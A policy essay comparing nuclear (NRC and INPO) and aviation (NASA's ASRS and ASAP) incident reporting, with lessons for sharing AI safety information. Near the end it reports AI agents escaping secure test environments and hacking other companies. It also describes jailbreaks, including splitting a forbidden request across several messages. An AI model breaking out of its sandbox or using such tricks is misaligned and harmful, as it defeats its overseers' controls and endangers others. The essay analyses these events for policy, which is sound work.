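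The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the model behind it. If analysts had left the loss of a single phase out of their model, they would not have estimated its risk until an event like the one at Byron showed that it could happen. The calculation is more useful for ranking known kinds of failure than for finding new ones, but it does give the agency a consistent record. Jordan told the NRC workshop that event reports and the precursor analysis had let the agency show real safety improvements over the previous five years.

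### Complaints about the burden

Plant operators have long complained that they have to report too much, and the NRC has partly agreed. At the 1990 workshop, Jordan gave the example of reports sent whenever control room ventilation was automatically sealed off. He called these "needless reports" because they helped nobody spot a safety problem. He wanted operators to concentrate on "important stuff" and warned that a very detailed rule would draw both sides into long legal arguments. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reports of events with little or no safety significance.

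Plants also worried about how the NRC would use the reports. Robert Martin, one of the agency's regional administrators, assured the workshop that the NRC did not use them for "bean counting". Jordan then told the same audience that licensee event reports were the main source for the NRC's performance indicators. Both men may have been right about their own part of the agency, but a plant manager listening to them could reasonably have concluded that the number of reports mattered.

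In August 2018 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring telephone calls except for declared emergencies, according to the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Non-Emergency Events* (2018). In slides posted by the NRC, the institute called these calls outdated and a burden with no benefit to public safety. It seemed content with the written report. In comments also posted by the NRC, it proposed the same 60-day limit for all written follow-up reports, since none seemed more important to the regulator than the licensee event report.

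NRC staff recommended evaluating the request within the agency's rulemaking process. In a later presentation, the NRC said that it could eliminate six of the notices and that two needed clearer guidance. The staff would keep the calls about required shutdowns and emergency departures from the technical specifications. They would drop others, including the call about emergency cooling water entering the reactor's cooling circuit.

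Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its rules, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In 2026 the NRC merged its work on the telephone calls into one of the resulting packages, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). The agency proposed that package in September 2026, with 30 days for public comment. According to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), the package would update the reporting of non-emergency events, reduce routine reporting and revise the duty to report defects, the kind of duty that Babcock & Wilcox had neglected.

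The NRC had planned to propose this package in May and publish the final version in November. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) put the final versions of several related rules in February and March 2027, so this one may well not come before then. The basic design still looks secure, since the NRC's new rules for future reactors, known as Part 53, keep both an immediate notice and a written report within 60 days (eCFR, *Licensee event report system*).

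Dropping some calls is reasonable if the NRC would do nothing with them before the written report arrives. The call about emergency cooling water is harder to justify dropping. At both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, that water was flowing until the operators cut it off. A plant that declared an emergency would still have to call within an hour. But the NRC might not get a call about a near-miss that ended in 20 minutes, as the one at Davis-Besse did, unless it met another trigger. The agency would then depend more on its inspectors to hear about it early, but in 2026 it approved a cut in safety inspection resources that the law firm Morgan Lewis puts at about 38 percent.

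## How INPO and the NRC share information, and who may see it

INPO's reviewers look more closely at a plant than NRC inspectors do, and INPO collects reports of many small faults that plants don't have to report to the government. An agreement the two bodies first signed in 1981 governs how much of this information the NRC may see. Federal courts have settled that the public may see very little of it.

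The NRC began to depend on INPO early. In 1982 it endorsed plants' use of INPO's event-screening programme because the programme spared each plant from hiring a large staff to sift through the industry's raw reports.

### What INPO gives the NRC

The terms changed over the years. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO sets them out in detail. *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (Andersen, 2010) reports that a 2010 revision only renamed one of INPO's products. *Coordination Meeting on Training-Related Issues* (Cowdrey, 2019), a summary of a meeting between the two bodies, shows that they were by then using a successor dated September 2013. Under the 2007 terms, the NRC's access depended on the type of material.

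| INPO material | What the NRC received | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Event reports and other lessons sent to all plants | Final copies, which staff could read on the NRC's internal network | No release to the public |
| Evaluations of individual plants | A chance to read them at the plant or at INPO's offices in Atlanta | The NRC would pursue a finding only if it was a significant safety problem and the agency had no other reasonable way to meet its legal duties |
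| Equipment failure database | Direct access | Set by a separate contract |
| Plant performance figures | Selected figures, mostly on request | Confidential for named plants; the NRC had to check a figure with the plant before basing a decision about that plant on it |
| Monthly operating data, including shutdowns and their causes | A transfer every quarter | None |

INPO shares only some of its information with the NRC. In the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2019), officials explained that the agency has no access to the operating experience reports on INPO's Nuclear Network. The NRC shared less with INPO, since it generally could not give INPO anything that it withheld from the public. The NRC could send observers to INPO's plant evaluations, with the plant's consent, and INPO could nominate industry experts to join the NRC's investigations of serious incidents.

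If an INPO visit led a plant to discover that it had broken an NRC rule, the NRC agreed to treat the violation as one the plant had found itself. NRC policy is generally more lenient towards such violations, so a company had less to fear from an INPO visit.

Neither side could enforce these terms. The NRC kept the right to depart from them whenever its legal duties required, and promised only to warn INPO first if practical.

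The NRC stations resident inspectors at each plant, and in August 1990 it began requiring them to read every INPO evaluation of their plant. According to GAO, inspectors had to record that they had read each evaluation and compare it with the NRC's own findings. They could not take the report away, copy it for colleagues or use it as the basis for regulatory action. If it raised an urgent safety question, they could ask the company what it had done about the problem. The ban on copies also affects public access, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law that lets anyone request government records, generally covers only records that an agency holds.

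### If a plant fails to report

The 2007 agreement did not explicitly require INPO to report a plant that concealed a safety problem. The plant itself remained legally responsible for reporting. INPO did agree to tell the NRC, on regular conference calls, which events it had judged significant in its own screening. Each side also agreed to lift restrictions on information once it had verified the information and found it important to a significant safety conclusion.

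The earlier 1988 agreement, which the NRC has published, came closer to imposing a duty. In it, INPO and the NRC promised their best efforts and "a reasonable degree of care" to get significant safety information to each other in time. The 2007 version kept only the promise of best efforts.

This left the resident inspector as the main check. Under the 1990 procedures, the inspector had to make sure the plant had reported any significant safety issue that INPO identified. That worked only if INPO's written evaluation described the problem clearly. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general, and they could not name a case in which reading one had led the agency to pursue a safety problem. They thought this was because inspectors already knew about the serious problems. That may be right, but findings too vague to act on would also explain it. INPO's concerns about Peach Bottom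 did reach the NRC in the 1980s, so information could get through when INPO wanted it to.

### GAO's review and the missing public notices

In May 1990 two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked GAO to find out whether the NRC was leaving its own work to INPO. GAO examined whether the agency used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections and INPO's warnings in place of its own public notices. Between June 1990 and February 1991, GAO's staff reviewed the INPO documents in the NRC's files and interviewed officials at the NRC and INPO.

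GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO for inspections at the time of its review, but the NRC had done so before. It had increased its special team inspections of how plants were managed from three in 1979 to ten in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO had begun similar evaluations. In both the 1988 and 2007 agreements, the NRC also said it intended to minimise its duplication of INPO's work where it thought this appropriate.

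GAO was more critical about the notices. The NRC decided not to issue roughly 12 over two years, or about six a year, while it issued about 90 a year. So it issued no notice on about one in 16 of the matters that its staff thought worth one. These figures came from NRC staff, and GAO does not seem to have checked the count. One of the unissued notices concerned relief valves at three plants. Wrong settings could make the valves leak or discharge too much, which might disable the safety system they were attached to. NRC staff dropped the notice because INPO warned the plants while they were still drafting it.

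The NRC also sometimes skipped a notice because the equipment's manufacturer had already warned its customers. The public lost little information in those cases, because the NRC published the manufacturers' reports.

The NRC accepted GAO's recommendation. In July 1991 its chairman, Ivan Selin, wrote to Markey that staff would issue a notice whenever safety required one, whether or not INPO had already told the industry. Travers (1999) reported in *Use of Industry Operational Experience in Lieu of Information Notices*, a paper for the NRC's commissioners (SECY-99-117), that the NRC had agreed in 1988 to look at INPO's reports to decide whether its own notice was needed. From 1993 it would look at them only for extra technical information.

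Travers estimated that under the new policy the NRC was writing about four duplicate notices a year, which took 0.3 of one full-time job, or about four weeks of one person's work per notice. That is little work for a public record of what the regulator considers a shared safety problem. The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute complained that plants had to respond to the same lesson twice.

NRC staff wanted to solve this by persuading INPO to make its event reports public. INPO was willing to discuss the idea in 1999, but its reports stayed closed. By 2007 the NRC had weakened the commitment Selin made to Markey. Under that year's agreement, it could not skip a notice solely because INPO had covered the subject, but it could consider INPO's work as a factor.

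### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

Citizens' groups wanted to read INPO's reports. In April 1990 Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition concerned about a reactor in New York State, wrote to Senator Alfonse D'Amato complaining that INPO was inspecting plants in place of the government and keeping the results secret. The coalition said that citizens who had obtained INPO's reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had found many problems that the NRC's licensing process had not addressed. The NRC published the letter together with the 1988 agreement.

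The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for INPO's event reports in 1984 and sued when the agency refused. The case depended on FOIA's Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Congress had not defined "confidential". Since *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had treated business information as confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or seriously damage the supplier's competitive position.

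In March 1990 a trial judge ruled for the NRC. According to GAO, the court found that the agency would be less efficient and effective if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality to INPO. In August 1992 the full D.C. Circuit upheld this result in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. But by a 7 to 4 vote, it changed the test for information that a company gives the government voluntarily. An agency could now withhold such information if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The agency had to prove the custom but no longer had to prove any harm. The older, stricter test still applied to information that the government compelled a company to provide.

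Judge James Buckley, writing for the majority, justified the difference by reasoning that a company required to file reports must keep filing them after the government publishes one, although it may write the next one less candidly, while a company that volunteers information can stop. Critical Mass warned that agencies and companies could agree to keep submissions voluntary to hide them. The majority replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its legal powers in the way that would make the most information public.

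Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote the dissent and would have kept the harm test for all business information. She objected that under the majority's rule, a court would no longer check independently whether a supplier's habit of secrecy was reasonable or served the purpose of the exemption. INPO's reports illustrate her concern. INPO customarily kept them private, so they easily met the new test, however useful they might have been to people living near a plant.

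The decision also made voluntary submission more valuable to INPO. If the NRC had required plants to hand over the same reports, it would have had to show that disclosure would cause harm before it could withhold them. Competitive harm would have been hard to show in 1992, when most power companies had regional monopolies. The NRC also could not easily have argued that it would lose access to reports it required, though it could have argued that their quality would suffer. Requiring the reports would therefore have created a real risk that the NRC would have to release them.

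### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

The Supreme Court dropped the older test's requirement of substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps, and a grocery trade group fought the release. The Court held 6 to 3 that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

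Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the old test demanded too much, but he would still have required an agency to show that disclosure would genuinely harm the owner's business. Sonia Sotomayor and Ginsburg, who had moved to the Supreme Court in 1993, joined his opinion.

| | Information a company volunteers | Information the government requires |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit, 1974 to 1992 | Confidential if release would probably harm the government's access to information or the supplier's competitive position | The same |
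| D.C. Circuit, 1992 to 2019 | Confidential if the supplier customarily keeps it private | Confidential only if release would probably do one of those harms |
| Since *Argus Leader* | Confidential at least if the owner keeps it private and the government has promised privacy | The same |

Requiring a report therefore no longer triggers a stricter definition of "confidential," but it can still change the protection in other ways. A plant that files a licensee event report knows that the NRC will publish it, so the plant has no promise of privacy to rely on, and it can't keep those facts secret by also giving them to INPO. A legislature can instead require a report and exempt it from disclosure, as California did for reports under SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Lawmakers who create a reporting duty need to state who may read the reports, because otherwise access will depend on what the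 agency promises and how the company usually treats such information.

Exemption 4 covers only commercial or financial information, although courts have read that broadly enough to include INPO's reports. Since 2016 an agency has also had to foresee some harm from disclosure before withholding a record, and judges have disagreed about how much this requires for business information. The exemption does not stop an agency from acting on what it reads, and it does not determine what a company must disclose in a legal proceeding. NRC staff told GAO that a plant seeking a licence should disclose INPO's findings to the licensing board if they were relevant to a disputed issue, and that INPO itself might have to produce its results if a party subpoenaed them.

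In November 2019, five months after *Argus Leader*, the NRC rejected a request for old INPO reports, which it had also refused to release after a 2008 request. The NRC asked INPO for its views, INPO confirmed that it considered the reports confidential, and the NRC withheld every one it had. Judging by its number, one of them dated from 1981 and described a plant's loss of auxiliary power. Publishing a 38-year-old account of an electrical fault would be unlikely to hurt anyone's business, and it's hard to see how it would make operators less candid today.

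### The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse

INPO and the NRC could see far more than the public, but their access did not prevent severe corrosion at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the relief valve had stuck open in 1977. In March 2002, workers were repairing cracked nozzles, the tubes through which the control rods pass into the reactor. They found a cavity about six inches deep in the steel lid next to one nozzle. Cooling water had leaked through a crack in the nozzle, and the boric acid in it had eaten away the steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining did not break, so this too was a near-miss.

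Both organisations already knew about the danger. INPO had circulated reports on boric acid corrosion since the 1980s. In 1988 the NRC had asked operators of this type of reactor to show that they had programmes to find small leaks before the acid damaged the steel. In August 2001, after inspectors found serious nozzle cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the NRC sent a bulletin asking about nozzle inspections. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of that year, then let it run until mid-February 2002.

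There were also warning signs at the plant itself. Rust particles had been clogging the filters of its radiation monitors, and workers had left acid deposits on the lid after cleaning it in 2000. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, misled the NRC about how well it had inspected and cleaned the lid. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. A mandatory report is of little use if the company lies in it, and neither INPO nor the NRC had checked the lid for itself.

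A task force reported in September 2002 that the NRC had cut back or ended several of its programmes for learning from operating experience without assessing the effect. A second group examined these programmes in more detail. Its *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report* (Ader, Barker and colleagues, 2003) found that the NRC was collecting, screening and analysing events but had no clear plan for how those activities should fit together or feed into inspections and licensing. The agency had not updated its main procedures since it broke up its operating-data office in 1999, and nobody was responsible for coordinating the work.

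NRC staff had difficulty getting much of the data, and information about industry problems did not routinely reach the agency's technical experts. Staff who noticed something that might affect other plants had no clear way to pass it on. Ader and colleagues also found that the NRC tracked trends but rarely investigated what they meant or whether its earlier warnings had worked, which they considered a significant weakness. The Kemeny Commission had criticised the NRC for much the same thing in 1979.

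Ader and colleagues were NRC employees reviewing their own agency, which if anything makes their criticism more credible. They focused on how the NRC handled information it already had, a problem that more access to INPO's files would not have fixed.

The NRC had started to make changes while Ader and colleagues were working. It reorganised its operating-experience staff, revised an inspection procedure so that inspectors would use past events more, and reviewed old notices for matters that needed follow-up. Ader and colleagues thought it was too soon to know whether these steps had worked. They recommended central coordination, better access to data and regular checks on the programme. The programme that the NRC set up in 2004, with the Clearinghouse to screen reports, adopted much of what they recommended.

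In 2003, after several leaks of borated water had corroded reactor parts, INPO added team visits to check how plants protected their main cooling circuits, according to its chapter in the NRC report of May 2026. The visits addressed a weakness that better paperwork could not, because a visiting team can ask to see the parts themselves.

### Depending on INPO in 2026

The question that Kostmayer and Markey put to GAO has come up again as the NRC cuts back its inspections. In April, Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh described INPO's reviews as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over operator and maintenance training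 to INPO.

This arrangement depends on companies joining INPO, and some new ones are hesitating. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. INPO says it already works with or is in talks with most of the leading companies, and many of the newcomers are years from generating power. A commercial reactor owner that stayed out of INPO would still have to send event reports to the NRC, but the resident inspector would have no INPO evaluation to read.

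## Aviation's confidential reports to a neutral agency

People who work in US aviation can report to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. NASA neither regulates airlines nor answers to them, whereas INPO belongs to the nuclear companies it reviews and the NRC can punish those companies.

Like INPO, the system grew out of an accident that an earlier near-miss should have helped prevent. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports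 Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 but soon handed the reports to NASA. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA still pays for the programme. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

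### What the reporter gets

Anyone can file a report. In NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a private pilot describes flying low along the California coast near Monterey after calling air traffic control at least four times and getting no answer. The pilot strayed for about a minute into airspace that requires radio contact.

The FAA could still find that this pilot broke a rule. But under the terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it would not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions held:

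- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot could prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them in enforcement. The FAA never sees who filed a report, so the waiver matters only if it learns of the violation some other way, for example from a controller. Neither promise covers accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports on with the reporter's name attached. Accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Department of Justice. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality in running the system.

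### From a report to a corrected chart

In 2023 NASA sent out an alert about Gipper, a radio beacon where aircraft sometimes circle while they wait. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the alert and the steps each report goes through.

A report arrives online or by post, and NASA date-stamps it. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If it describes a hazard that someone else could fix, they can send an alert with the identifying details removed. They send urgent matters as an alert bulletin and less urgent ones as a "For Your Information" notice, which is what Gipper got. NASA discusses some alerts with the FAA in a monthly call.

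The analysts also choose some reports for fuller study. They may call the reporter to clarify details, and they combine reports of the same event into one record. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. After a final check, NASA adds the record to a public database and destroys the original.

NASA can't order anyone to fix anything. In the Gipper case, an FAA office replied that two of its charts showed different turn directions at the beacon. It warned the controllers in Chicago and expected to correct the charts by October 5. Another alert that year concerned confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but said it would enlarge the painted X there and move it closer to the runway edge.

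NASA had received over 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It also credits the system with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. This is NASA's assessment of its own programme, and it acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents prevented.

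The system received 11,992 reports in June 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots filed almost half, and mechanics filed 289. Reading so many reports is expensive. In an older article, the news organisation InvestigateWest reported that staff fully processed only 20 percent of reports, and the system's director said its funding had been flat since 1997.

### Reviewing reports inside the airline

NASA removes the details an airline would need to retrain a particular crew or correct its own procedures. Airlines can get those details through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to a committee of a company manager, an FAA inspector and, where there is a union, its representative.

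The committee investigates and tries to find a response that every member can accept. If it can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency takes no action against an employee whose report is accepted, although they may have to complete training or counselling, and they lose the protection if they don't. The company can't use the report to discipline them either, but it can act on evidence it finds independently.

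The committee excludes reckless and intentional violations, as well as reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. No deadline applies if the FAA would not have learned of the event without the report.

ASAP is weaker when the company itself is the problem. The committee can recommend a change, such as a new maintenance procedure, but the company may refuse if it records its reason. If an employee's report shows that the company broke a rule, the FAA may handle the violation through a separate scheme, described in *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). The FAA's policy is to forgo enforcement when a company finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly fixes the cause.

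### The notice that airlines must give

Voluntary reports don't replace compulsory ones. The eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB of any accident immediately and file a written report within 10 days. An accident is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft.

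The operator must also give immediate notice of listed "serious incidents", some of which cause no harm. They include an airliner landing on a taxiway and a runway incursion that forces a crew to act at once to avoid a collision. The operator files a written report on these incidents only if the NTSB asks for one. US aviation rules require notice of some near-misses, as NRC rules do, but the list is short and fairly specific.

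In a report NASA published in August 2026, a corporate jet's captain described an approach to Hayward, California, during which the collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to manoeuvre and a small aircraft passed about 300 feet below. The captain had already seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no conflict. The list required the operator to notify the NTSB only if following the instruction was necessary to avoid a substantial risk of collision, so on the captain's account it probably didn't have to. But the captain added that such warnings happen regularly there because the airspace design funnels small aircraft through that point. A rule applied to each event separately would miss this pattern.

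More serious events can enter several channels at once. Suppose an airliner brakes hard during take-off because another aircraft has entered the runway. The airline must notify the NTSB. The pilots can report to their ASAP committee and to NASA, and the airline can send NASA a copy of the ASAP report. According to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012), the controller can use a similar FAA programme, whose reports also go into NASA's database. If the airline finds that its procedures broke a rule, it can disclose that separately.

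| Channel | Who reports | Who receives it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone, voluntarily | NASA | No FAA fine or suspension for qualifying inadvertent violations |
| ASAP | Employees of a participating company, voluntarily | A committee of the company, the FAA and any union | No FAA action on an accepted report, and no company discipline based on it |
| Voluntary disclosure | The company | The FAA | No enforcement action if the company promptly fixes the cause |
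| NTSB notice | The aircraft's operator, by law | The NTSB | None from filing |

The overlap takes some effort, but it lets the NTSB investigate the event, the airline retrain its crew, and NASA tell the rest of the industry.

### Why the reports can't be counted

The FAA warns against using ASRS reports to work out how common a problem is or whether it is growing. People choose whether to report, and NASA doesn't generally check what they write. Suppose one airport has 200 close calls a year and staff report 10 percent of them, while another has 50 and staff report 60 percent. NASA would get 20 reports about the first and 30 about the second, although the first had four times as many close calls.

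The yearly totals are just as hard to interpret. NASA called the rise in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Reports rose from 65,656 in 2020 to 106,087 in 2023, but the total was 107,879 in 2019, before the pandemic cut air travel. Most of the increase may have come from people flying again.

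The gap between reports and events became clear after January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB that six reporting systems, including ASRS and ASAP, had together averaged slightly more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The Army's own safety system contained no near-misses there. Position data showed such aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other about 67 times a year, and within 1,000 feet nearly 790 times a year. Not all of these encounters were necessarily dangerous, and the industry had no standard definition of a dangerous one.

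Even so, the few reports described the right problems, including helicopters flying too high and trouble with air traffic control communications. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but didn't analyse it sufficiently or act in time. The NRC had made much the same mistake with its reports before Three Mile Island. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, a news report on the board's hearing, quotes Price saying that FAA managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". A neutral recipient can make people more willing to report, but the regulator still decides whether to act. In the same August 2026 newsletter, a controller who had watched a near-collision on the approach to Teterboro, New Jersey, wrote that controllers had been "screaming about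 this for years".

### What AI employees could use

A neutral agency could suit AI company employees who see a near-miss and don't trust their managers to deal with it. It could check the details by telephone, remove the names and publish the lesson, much as NASA does.

The FAA's waiver would help AI researchers much less because, unlike pilots, they have no government licence to lose. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for revealing company secrets, so they would need protection from their employer, which the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 are meant to provide. ASAP's ban on using a report for company discipline is a closer model. Wei and Heim point out that ASAP relies on partnership with unions, which hardly exist in AI. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* web page lists a union as optional, so a committee could work without one, but then no member would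 be there to represent the employee.

Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because only a few people may know about a particular failure in a laboratory, whereas many pilots fly into Teterboro. Until 1995 the ASRS database left out even the make and model of the aircraft. An AI database that left out the model and the company might protect the reporter, but other developers would find it harder to tell whether they had the same fault. The agency would also need specialists who don't work at a laboratory, and they would be harder to find than the retired pilots NASA can hire, because few people have retired from building frontier AI.

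### What AI companies would need

Many AI near-misses will have no human witness. If a permission check blocks a coding agent's command to erase a company's code, the only trace may be in the logs of the developer or its customer. These logs are like the position data around Reagan National, which revealed far more close encounters than people reported. A channel that relied on employees to volunteer what they noticed would miss most such events, so companies would have to search their logs and report what they find.

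ASRS offers companies little reason to do this, because its immunity is for individuals. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme is closer to what they would need, but it works by waiving penalties, so it offers nothing for a near-miss that breaks no rule. For those events, companies would want protection from lawsuits and from competitors, which safe-harbour proposals for AI developers try to provide.

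AI developers would also have to join. NASA runs a similar system for railways, and Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, some of which later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute ASRS's success partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in its design. They doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, would join as readily. There are far fewer frontier developers than railroads, but a single refusal could leave out a large share of the most capable models.

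## What the AI laboratories share among themselves

Six of the largest AI developers already have a way to warn each other in confidence. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. In May 2026, the Forum listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for reporting safety incidents.

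### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers deciding what the companies could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had already tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on misuse.

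Under the agreement, anything a member shares must fall into one of three categories.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to fool the model, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
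| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy |

The recipients may use the information only for purposes that the Frontier Model Forum has listed:

- detecting threats and gathering intelligence on attackers
- developing models more safely, for example by generating training data to close a known safety gap
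- preparing for safety and security incidents
- designing safety and security evaluations
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring for unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse
- finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

If one member finds that a forbidden request gets past its model's safeguards when the user splits it across several messages, another member could add this trick to its own tests and train its model to resist it. The second member would not be allowed to use the same material to make its model write better code. This limit makes sharing with a rival safer, but it is probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read how a competitor got the best hacking performance out of its model can't forget it when working on a product.

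The listed purposes don't include warning other people, so a member that learns of a flaw through the Forum isn't clearly allowed to warn its customers or a company that might be attacked. A member that discovers the flaw itself can tell anyone it likes. Babcock & Wilcox's customers were the people who most needed to hear about the stuck valves.

### Antitrust law and trade secrets

The Forum's members compete with each other, so antitrust law limits what they can discuss. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to raise prices or restrict output, and a court may treat an exchange of information about future products or prices as evidence of such an agreement. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance and protect intellectual property, but it hasn't publicly explained how.

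Telling rivals about a jailbreak probably carries little antitrust risk, since it doesn't settle what anyone will sell or when. Agreeing that nobody will release a model until everyone has fixed the jailbreak would be riskier, because that delays products, however good the reason. A body that required all its members to act on a warning, as INPO does, could face this problem. INPO faced less of this risk in its early years, when its members were mostly regional monopolies.

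In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) argues that Congress should create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability.

Some competitors already suspect the largest laboratories of using safety to protect their position. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, but an exchange limited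 to six companies does give them warnings that smaller developers don't get. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### What the members exchanged in the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols during the first year of their information-sharing agreement. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about subjects such as biology or hacking that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May it said the sharing had led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms.

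These claims are plausible, but the Forum didn't say how many items its members had shared. It gave no example of a flaw that one company found and another then fixed, and it cited no outside assessment. An outsider can't tell whether the companies exchange warnings every day or a few times a year, or whether one of them supplies most of the material.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. The laboratories could still publish how many reports they share without creating that risk. NASA promises pilots confidentiality and still publishes how many reports it receives and how many alerts it sends.

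### Whether an agent's misbehaviour fits

The agreement clearly covers jailbreaks, since the Forum gives them as an example. It is less clear whether the agreement covers actions that an AI agent takes during a test without being told to.

This had become a practical question by August 2026, when *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discussed agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked into other companies. The agents had reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

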